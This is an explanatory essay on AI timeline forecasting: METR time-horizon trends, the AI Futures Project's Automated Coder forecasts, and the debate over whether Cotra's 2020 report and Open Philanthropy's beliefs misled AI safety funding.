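The 2020 report offered few near-term tests. Cotra wrote in 2022 that she had not followed individual advances closely because her framework made few predictions about what AI would be able to do in the near future. She compared the problem to asking how well a mouse could write code if people had bred mice for coding over thousands of years. A reader who doubted her medium-horizon anchor in 2021 had no obvious way to check by 2023 whether the doubt was justified.

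Trends fitted to test results also avoid Yudkowsky's objection to the anchors, that brains and computers don't use computation in comparable ways. Expert surveys were no substitute, since a 2023 survey gave either 2047 or 2116 for human-level AI, depending on how the question was worded.

### How long is long enough?

METR's trend gives a date only when a forecaster chooses the task length at which something important happens, and forecasters have chosen different lengths. Kwa and colleagues chose one month, partly because Ngo had argued that a one-month AGI would outperform people at the most valuable work, and partly because new employees take about a month to become useful.

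| Forecast | Task length and reliability | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, March 2025 | One month at 50% | Month-long software tasks | Mid-2029 |
| Redwood Research, 2025 | One month at 80% | AI research may start to speed up substantially | About 2029 |
| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | Three years at 80% | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | One year at 80% | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |

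The second row comes from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The post extrapolates a 170-day doubling time over four years, which lengthens the horizon nearly 400-fold.

Kokotajlo cut his horizon requirement from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, not because of any measurement. If horizons double every four months, this cut alone brings his forecast date forward by about six months, roughly a third of his total revision. In December he had wondered whether a horizon of one month might be enough or whether AI would need one of 100 years. Those lengths are ten doublings apart, which would take more than three years at the same pace.

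According to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo argues for a short time-horizon requirement because an Automated Coder needs only to reach "escape velocity", where its time horizon grows fast enough to stay ahead of the tasks it has to do. Lifland, who expected the Automated Coder later, admitted that he did not fully understand the argument.

The shape of the trend matters even more. Kokotajlo's group argues that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so its time horizon must at some point become infinite. A steady exponential never becomes infinite, but a trend can if each doubling takes less time than the last. The table applies three versions of the trend to the 11 doublings in the earlier example, starting from a doubling time of four months.

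| Each doubling compared with the last | Months to go from one hour to one working year |
|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 27 |
| The same | 44 |
| 10% longer | 74 |

Thomas Kwa, the first author of the time horizon paper, complained mainly that the AI Futures Model depends too much on one setting. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he noted that changing whether time horizon doublings get easier or harder could move the model's forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He admired the model's detail but thought its 33 parameters, compared with eight in his alternative, made it harder to understand and easier to fit to noise.

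A forecaster who uses time horizons still has to guess a threshold, as Cotra did. This guess is easier to revise than hers because forecasters can see from each new AI model what a given horizon means in practice. When Cotra set her compute requirement, existing systems were many orders of magnitude below it.

### Limits of the measurement

METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, since few of them are that long. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of software, extrapolates METR's trend to a time horizon of one working year but follows METR's rule of leaving out any AI model with a horizon above 16 hours. METR's measurements are therefore least reliable for the models most relevant to a forecast made in 2026.

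Longer tasks would help, but they take a lot of human time. Three people each spending a month on one task would work about 500 hours, so five such tasks would take as many hours as all the human attempts in the original study. Kokotajlo worried that METR would have basically given up on measuring horizons by 2027, just when forecasters would want to know whether the trend was accelerating.

A model's time horizon can also fall when its abilities grow. If the model improves only on the easiest tasks, the fitted curve can become steeper and cross 50% at a shorter task length. Kokotajlo guessed that this made little difference in practice. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's public data with other statistical models. It finds that the time humans take on a task is a good guide overall to how difficult the task is for AI, but that the relationship has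 a kink for tasks of two to 30 minutes. Kwa and colleagues had already named one limitation of the original task set, a gap between tasks of under a minute and those of about four minutes or more.

A single time horizon also hides large differences between kinds of task. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that METR could score all its tasks automatically, and that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. The difference had become very large by 2026, when, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), AI could often complete enormous software engineering jobs if the results were easy to check. A horizon measured on those jobs would be a poor guide to work that nobody can check quickly.

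### Coding speed-up and revenue

In its second update of the year, in August 2026, Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project reduced its dependence on time horizons. It said that the method had "huge weaknesses" because nobody knew which horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon did. The group added two other ways to set the compute requirement and gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

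A simple version of the calculation assumes that the extra speed, which is uplift minus one, doubles at a constant rate until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a final uplift of 20. With these estimates, the extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. Raising the final uplift to 32, the full model's middle value, adds less than four months.

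| Uplift in August 2026 | Who or what suggests it | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | High end of the same study | Spring 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | Spring 2028 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic's staff | Autumn 2027 |

Each row's date uses Kokotajlo's other two inputs. The dates span about two and a half years, whereas Kwa's extremes for time horizon were two decades apart. But the current size of the speed-up is in dispute, and each source has an obvious bias. METR thought its study underestimated the speed-up, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees were rating their own work with their employer's product. The group hoped that such a bias would be roughly constant, in which case it would affect the level more than the doubling time.

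The other new input was revenue. In December the group had described a crude version in which AI companies' revenue, about $20 billion, keeps growing 4.1-fold a year and reaches $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. In the August version, the leading company's revenue depends on AI's measured capabilities instead of the date, and the group guesses how much revenue would correspond to an Automated Coder. Revenue is recorded, but it also depends on prices and on how much computation a company sets aside for customers.

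All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found striking. The agreement is weaker support for those dates than it looks, because the same few people chose the inputs for every method and the full forecasts all use one model with the same assumptions about compute growth. The group tried not to look at the results while choosing most of its inputs, but acknowledged that it might still have unconsciously favoured its existing views.

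By then the group had also become less sure about the measure it had inherited from Cotra, writing that the idea of training compute "as a single scalar that determines capability seems increasingly fraught". Its website began to show a combined benchmark score instead of effective compute.

### Cotra's 2026 forecasts

Cotra has since joined METR, and her recent forecasts use the same kind of evidence. In January 2026 she predicted the year-end values of several measures, including AI companies' revenue and a combined benchmark score. At the time, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours. The trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours by December, and she raised her median forecast to 24 hours in case the recent, faster growth continued.

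Within two months she thought this was clearly too low. In *hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she scored ten of her other predictions five months early. She went back to her list after AI systems proved dozens of obscure theorems. She had predicted that AI would be unable to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year, but found this harder to score than she had assumed.

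## Did the report help or mislead AI safety strategy?

By the end of 2025, Cotra, Karnofsky and Kokotajlo all expected transformative AI well before 2050. That December, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what harm the 2050 date had done while people believed it, in a post on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum titled *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He wrote that he had been criticising Open Philanthropy in private and felt guilty that its defenders had not had a chance to answer, so he set out his view and asked insiders to refute it.

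### Yudkowsky's charge

Yudkowsky claimed that before ChatGPT, Open Philanthropy and the effective altruists around Oxford held two bad beliefs: that the median estimate for AGI was 30 or more years away, and that the chance of AI ruin was 10% or less. He cited Cotra's report as an example of the first and Carlsmith's paper on power-seeking AI as an example of the second. He said these beliefs controlled funding and that Open Philanthropy promoted them at the expense of saner ones.

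As evidence, he recalled foundation staff telling him in person that Cotra and Carlsmith represented the foundation's view, and that it would use this view to decide whether to fund the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. His account is specific, but his institute wanted the money. The insiders who replied did not dispute that the conversation took place, though they disagreed about what followed from it.

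Yudkowsky also said that evidence of tolerated dissent would not persuade him, because an organisation can invite dissenters to speak and still act on a single view. He wanted cases from before ChatGPT in which people with shorter timelines or greater fears had controlled substantial funds or the foundation's publicity. He thought public concessions of a 10% chance by 2036 made things worse. He compared them to a man in an expensive suit on a sinking ship who stands up while another passenger is shouting about lifeboats and announces a 10% chance of sinking within the week.

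The ship comparison assumes that the other passengers would have listened to the shouting if the man in the suit had kept quiet. Yudkowsky accepted that his case depended on this. He thought the foundation believed that, without it, even fewer people would have taken MIRI seriously, but he was not sure that was true.

His criticism makes separate claims about the date, the method and the decisions, and each could be true without the others. Karnofsky, who oversaw the foundation's AI work from 2016 to 2022, responded mainly to the claim about decisions. He compared himself to a trader who cares a lot about whether to buy or sell a stock and which risks to hedge, but puts much less work into fully forecasting its price.

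### Was the median too late?

The clearest agreement with Yudkowsky came from a safety researcher who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI while Open Philanthropy was funding it. He is evidently Rohin Shah, who earned his doctorate there and had reviewed Cotra's draft. Shah said that if someone had to assign beliefs to the foundation around 2020, a median of about 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin would be fair, though it would leave out a great deal of detail. His concession is more credible because he had seen some of the foundation's thinking from the inside and was otherwise defending it.

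Karnofsky said his November 2021 post on treating the 2020 report as a bound also described his views for several years before it. He now put the chance of transformative AI by about 2031 above 50%, and accepted that his old dates might count as bad. In his defence, he said very few people had made equally specific forecasts that now looked better. He named Kokotajlo as someone who had been more correct than he was in an exchange between them.

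Cotra cannot easily dismiss the median as only her model's output. In her 2022 update, she wrote that the model's results had been roughly close to her overall judgement in 2020, although her own probabilities had moved around a good deal.

People still disagree about when transformative AI will arrive, however, and some defend 2050. Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote Epoch AI's direct approach, pointed out in the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the thread that Cotra had set a very high bar, because her definition requires the world economy to grow 20% to 30% a year. He thought a median around 2050 was still reasonable by that definition, and gave his own as about 2045. Another commenter, titotal, objected that nobody could yet call any of these timelines bad, because neither AGI nor the catastrophe it might cause had happened.

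*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reported median AGI dates of 2050 from experts and 2047 from superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records. The definition was again demanding, since AI had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The dates assumed that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel's median probability that most of its members would agree it had arrived by then was 80%, so the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, slightly below Cotra's 47%. But the institute said that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

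| Who | Year of estimate | Date with even odds | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, in a bet | 2017 | 2030 | AI has killed everyone |
| Eight staff at the Future of Humanity Institute | 2017 | 2034 (middle answer) | AGI |
| Survey of AI researchers | 2017 | about 2061 | Machines do every task better than people |
| The 2020 report | 2020 | about 2050 | Transformative AI |
| Karnofsky | 2021 | 2060 | Transformative AI |
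| Barnett | 2025 | about 2045 | Transformative AI |
| Karnofsky | 2025 | about 2031 | Transformative AI |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 2026 | 2050 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 |

The second row comes from Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies risks to humanity's survival. He and seven colleagues had each drawn a probability curve without seeing the others'. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034 three times, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Ord still had the curves when he replied, so his evidence does not depend on memory. It largely refutes the part of Yudkowsky's charge about Oxford. William MacAskill added that Ord's own median in 2017 had been 15 years away.

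MacAskill also remembered that in 2017 close advisers to the foundation expected AGI within 10 to 20 years, and that people around it generally had shorter timelines than Cotra later published. One commenter explained why outsiders might have heard little about these shorter timelines, saying that at a private talk in 2018, about two people whom the foundation treated as senior advisers took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality. They feared that others would conclude that AI was important to get involved in without also concluding that it was dangerous.

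Other defenders in Yudkowsky's thread said the report had moved people towards earlier dates. One recalled that many effective altruists had expected AI even later, and that Cotra had argued fairly strongly against putting much probability after 2100. She had also said in footnotes that advisers she respected expected AI sooner. Both accounts can be true, because the report's date was late for Ord's colleagues and early for people who trusted the survey or had never thought about the subject.

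A commenter also examined Yudkowsky's own forecasts. Yudkowsky had made the 2017 bet, which he said at the time was not very serious, and had written in December 2022 that parents conceiving then "may have a fair chance" of seeing their child reach kindergarten. The commenter took these remarks to imply a median of 2028 to 2030 for AI that kills everyone, and guessed that Cotra's equivalent date would have been about 2056. He estimated that Yudkowsky's forecast would do better than Cotra's only if such an AI arrived before 2037, and put the chance of that at 55%.

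Yudkowsky answered that saying "I don't know" is better than saying a lot of wrong things. He had told Cotra that neither of them knew, that her premises were false, and that if she insisted on knowing which way she was wrong, her date was too late. The commenter replied that someone who forcefully attacks 2050 and hardly ever attacks much earlier dates is implying a forecast, even if he doesn't call it one. The commenter thought Cotra deserved some credit for resisting people whose forecasts might turn out to be too early, such as those who expected AGI by 2027.

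### Did the method deserve trust?

Writing on Astral Codex Ten in 2026, Alexander thought that most of Cotra's premises had held up better than those of her critics, and that she had understood unusually clearly how to think about a hard subject. Since correcting a couple of inputs would have given a forecast that looked far-sighted six years later, he called the report's history "a white pill for forecasting", meaning a reason for optimism about it, and took it as an answer to people who say that nobody can forecast AI at all.

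Alexander wrote that one bad estimate can ruin a project that is right about almost everything else. Cotra had published tools for varying her inputs, but her headline curve still gave less than a 10% chance of transformative AI arriving as early as people now consider most likely. Alexander was most confident that an unreliable forecast is no reason to feel safe, because the truth may be worse. He advised readers to adjust their views only slightly in response to such forecasts. He had helped write *AI 2027*, so he had some stake in the reputation of this kind of work.

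A critic soon answered him on LessWrong, arguing that the method was unsound whatever numbers went into it. The critic began with estimates made by multiplying several guesses, such as an estimate of the number of car dealerships in the United States. If each of five guesses is wrong by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about five. But this works only when every guess is roughly right. If one is wrong by a factor of a million, so is the answer, and careful work on the other four does not help.

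The compute requirement is the obvious candidate for such a guess, but an error in it moves the date less than the critic's argument suggests, because developers' progress toward the requirement is exponential. If Cotra's requirement was a million times too high, her date would be about 11 years too late at the 3.6-fold yearly growth that Alexander says she expected, and about six years too late at the 10.7-fold growth he gives as the measured rate. An error of a decade or more would still be large for anyone making plans, so the critic has a point, but a million-fold error does not make the forecast meaningless.

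The critic also objected to the evolution anchor because nematodes account for more than 90% of its computation. Alexander had answered this kind of complaint by saying that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, leaving the most plausible ones. The critic compared this to an economist who forecasts growth of 2.5%, but whose range includes a 10% chance of the Second Coming and a 10% chance of gifts from aliens. The two might cancel out, the critic argued, but a prime minister would still wonder about the other 80% of the forecast.

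That complaint is unfair to the anchor as a ceiling, because counting every animal is a deliberately generous way to estimate how much computation evolution needed. But Cotra also gave the anchor 10% of the weight as an estimate in its own right, and there the complaint is stronger. Cotra's own test with equal weights also showed that cancelling protects only the middle of the curve, not the early years that mattered most to the foundation.

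Shah defended the method with much more reservation, calling it the worst form of timeline prediction except for all the others that people had tried. His main worry was the assumption that the gap between natural and human designs is roughly the same in different fields. That assumption clashed with his intuitions, and he knew of only an eight-page document that supported it. He suggested comparing more artefacts, deciding in advance which measures count, and repeating the comparison with technology from 1950 and 2000 to see whether the gap stays the same. Nobody at the foundation did this, and Shah thought it had been right to spend the effort on Davidson's takeoff model instead.

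Another commenter pressed him on how much an argument should change anyone's beliefs if it is slightly crazy but the best available. Suppose a reader thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive before or after 2040. If a good argument for a late date would turn up 90% of the time when AGI is coming late and 30% of the time when it is coming early, hearing it should raise the reader's probability of a late date to 75%. A crazy argument for a late date is almost as easy to make when AGI is coming early as when it is coming late. If it would turn up 60% of the time when AGI is coming late and 50% when it is coming early, hearing it should raise the probability only to about 55%.

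Shah agreed with the logic but said he had used "crazy" loosely. He thought there was a middling chance that the 2020 report was a good general framework whose details would change, and he found it more informative than his intuition about how close AGI was. He also argued that people who start with almost no information can reasonably change their views a lot on weak evidence. The two disagreed less about how to update than about how likely the framework was to be right, which neither could measure.

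Kokotajlo's testimony is the best evidence that the framework helped someone reach an earlier date. In a comment quoted in the thread, he had called Cotra's report the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines. He compared it to a climate model and thought everyone's timelines should be variations on it, because people can express disagreements by changing its inputs. For example, someone who thinks data is the main obstacle can raise the compute requirement and slow the rate at which it falls. He recalled setting each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to what he believed and getting a median of around 2030.

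A sceptic asked Kokotajlo what use the model was if it could produce 2030 or 2050 equally well, and why he did not admit that his intuition came first. Kokotajlo thought that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he said it was hard to be sure. He agreed that people generally fit models to their intuitions, and saw models partly as a way to state and refine those intuitions. On that view, Cotra's spreadsheet was useful for finding out where two people disagreed, but outsiders had little reason to prefer her date to Kokotajlo's.

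Yudkowsky said he probably would not have objected if the foundation had labelled the report as obviously wrong but possibly something to build on. Cotra had put many warnings in the draft, but Karnofsky later told general readers that it was the main factor in his probabilities. One reader of the later exchange described making a different choice in 2015, when he had to estimate the 2025 market for carbon-fibre car parts and found that reasonable assumptions gave answers more than a thousandfold apart. He explained this in his introduction, gave no figure, and spent the rest of the report on possible developments and how to respond to each.

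### How far the date governed grants

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, which the foundation has funded, gave the most direct answer about the foundation's grant decisions in Yudkowsky's thread. He believed that most of its AI safety spending was aimed at scenarios with timelines shorter than 30 years and risk above 10%. Many staff held such views, he said, and many thought those scenarios were easier to influence. He said a funder doing what was best if AI were more than 30 years away would have made very different grants. As evidence, he cited Karnofsky's 2016 post on the chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

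Shah agreed that the median made little difference to technical research grants. Karnofsky said he had spent significant time between 2016 and 2022 asking what the foundation should do if it had ten, five or three years left. He considered a 10% to 50% chance of AGI by 2036 "plenty to motivate urgent action".

They all relied on the idea that work aimed at early arrival has more leverage. A commenter on *Broad timelines* supported this idea by arguing that few people are working on the problem now, less will have changed before the work is needed, and early arrival is probably more dangerous. The commenter added that planning for the near future makes it easier to think concretely.

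The size of the advantage determines how much this protects a funder from a wrong date. The table shows the share of the expected value of today's work that comes from worlds where transformative AI arrives by 2036. The columns use the probabilities Cotra gave for this in 2020 and 2022, and a probability of 50%.

| Value of today's work if AI arrives by 2036, compared with later | 15% chance by 2036 | 35% chance | 50% chance |
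|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 15% | 35% | 50% |
| Twice as high | 26% | 52% | 67% |
| Ten times as high | 64% | 84% | 91% |

If safety work does ten times as much good in worlds where transformative AI arrives early, a funder should mostly prepare for those worlds at any of these probabilities, and Cotra's error would hardly change which projects it chose. If the work does only twice as much good there, the choice depends on the forecast. Neither Shah nor Shlegeris estimated this ratio.

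These are also memories from late 2025, after ChatGPT had made short timelines respectable, and people tend to remember having taken seriously ideas that later became popular. Karnofsky was defending his own record, and Shah and Shlegeris had both led or joined groups that the foundation funded. None of them named a grant the foundation would have refused under a strict 30-year view. The 2016 post shows that the foundation planned for early arrival, but not how that plan affected each decision.

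Some evidence from before ChatGPT meets part of Yudkowsky's test. Davidson published his takeoff model, with its median of 2043, about two months after ChatGPT came out, but a commenter who had done much of the model's engineering said that the basic argument existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021 and that the report was nearly final well before ChatGPT's release. The foundation was therefore paying for research that pointed to earlier dates while Cotra's median was still its main public number. Karnofsky also wrote in August 2022 that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. The estimate of risk that Yudkowsky attributed to the foundation was below that range.

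The claim about shorter timelines did not persuade Yudkowsky. He thought papers tend to do net harm when funders tell researchers that AI is probably decades away but that they will pay for some papers just in case. Shlegeris called this a poor description of the staff's attitudes and asked whether Yudkowsky meant that Shlegeris's own points made no difference to the belief Yudkowsky had wanted people to contradict.

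### Whether grantees fitted their views to the funder's

Yudkowsky also argued that nobody had to order researchers to agree with Cotra, because the foundation could select people whose views it found reasonable and researchers could work out which views were good for their income.

Shah had expected this objection and said the foundation worked hard to prevent the problem. When he was at Berkeley, one of its staff refused to give him their opinion on a question because they did not want grantees to adapt to the foundation's beliefs, which frustrated him at the time. He still thought that some researchers might have conformed, and that some communities had certainly deferred to the foundation. He attributed this more to its reputation for good thinking than to its money, and said that rationalists deferred to Yudkowsky in much the same way. One refusal is evidence of a norm at the foundation,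 but it doesn't show how often grantees guessed the foundation's views anyway.

Yudkowsky gave superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, as an example. He suspected that those who worked for the foundation had sensed that it wanted them to be more sceptical than it was. He recalled that they had given AI only a 1% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A commenter who checked the report of a 2022 forecasting tournament found that its superforecasters had given at least 5%.

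Another commenter thought the forecasts suggested the opposite. In 2022, the superforecasters expected the largest training run to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. Cotra had predicted $1 billion by 2025, so forecasters who wanted to please the foundation would have moved towards her number. OpenAI probably exceeded their 2050 figure when it trained GPT-4.5, if Epoch AI's estimate of $400 million is about right. Jacob Steinhardt, a technical adviser to the foundation, had separately used its money to commission forecasts of AI progress, and those also turned out much too low. Yudkowsky then accepted that superforecasters might simply have been worse at judging AI than the foundation was.

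He still believed that the foundation's 2023 essay contest showed its real preferences, because the prizes went to critics who argued for later dates and lower risk. The reply was that the foundation ran the contest only because FTX had started a similar one and then collapsed, and that the foundation's staff did not seem excited by the entries. The foundation later increased its spending on AI, which fits the reply better than his view.

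### Choices that might have gone differently

The foundation gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016. By one commenter's account, it had considered grants of up to $1.5 million and chose the lowest amount partly because of the signal a larger grant would send. According to another account in the thread, academics the foundation consulted regarded MIRI as cranks, and staff worried about their own credibility. If these accounts are right, the foundation had a reason to keep its distance from MIRI four years before Cotra's report. It might still have relied on her forecast in a later rejection, but Yudkowsky gave no example.

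Public advocacy is a stronger candidate. A funder that expected AI in the 2030s might have spent more, and sooner, on warning the public. Yudkowsky thought that ChatGPT was the first thing to break the deadlock in public opinion, and that the foundation's influence was strongly harmful after that. But the advisers who demanded confidentiality in 2018 already took short timelines seriously, and kept quiet because they feared encouraging a race. Shah remembered few advocacy projects that were ready for funding in 2020. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy credited concrete progress mostly to people who had worked behind the scenes for years, and called public argument a small part of the work. These reasons for saying little in public apply whether AI is ten years away or thirty.

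A median of 30 years could also have favoured slow research and institution-building over work on existing systems. The foundation's 2021 call for proposals offers little support for this, because it funded deep learning projects of up to two years, and deep learning is the technology that short timelines would give reason to study. Karnofsky thought the people with the shortest timelines mainly wanted more money for alignment research and less effort on policy, and that following them would often have led to worse results. If the later date helped keep policy work going, it may have improved strategy in this respect, although Karnofsky had a strong reason to judge his own choices favourably.

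Forecasting took time and talent. Shah thought timelines mattered little for technical work beyond the fact that AI might come soon, and that arguing about them often divided people and wasted effort. A participant in the discussion of *Enough about AI timelines* disagreed, saying that timeline models had been very useful for the community's strategy and had sometimes implied later dates than the mood at AI companies and Bay Area parties suggested. Cotra's project took a little over a year of one researcher's time, a modest cost for a foundation that was giving away hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

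The best evidence that the report did harm concerns the pace and priority of spending. In a February 2021 question session, Cotra said that the difference between 2050 and 2032 was a big deal and "would make a difference to Open Phil's prioritization". She added that the foundation was trying to do projects that could convince it of much shorter timelines than hers. She said this years before anyone had a reputation to defend over the date. Her remarks are also compatible with what Shah and Shlegeris remembered, because a funder can aim its grants at early scenarios and still give AI too small a share of its budget if it thinks those scenarios are unlikely.

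The size of that harm is harder to establish. After Cotra moved her median to 2040, Cirstea complained on the Effective Altruism Forum that he knew of no change in the foundation's spending plans. He asked why it was considering spending over 20 or 50 years, but not also a plan to spend at least the AI portion within five to ten. If a ten-year shift in 2022 did not change the plans, an earlier date in 2020 might not have changed them either. Cotra said in 2022 that the foundation already wanted to spend more on AI than its staff could evaluate. Karnofsky went further in 2025, saying that even if AGI were a year away, he would not wish the foundation had tried to maximise the amount it gave out.
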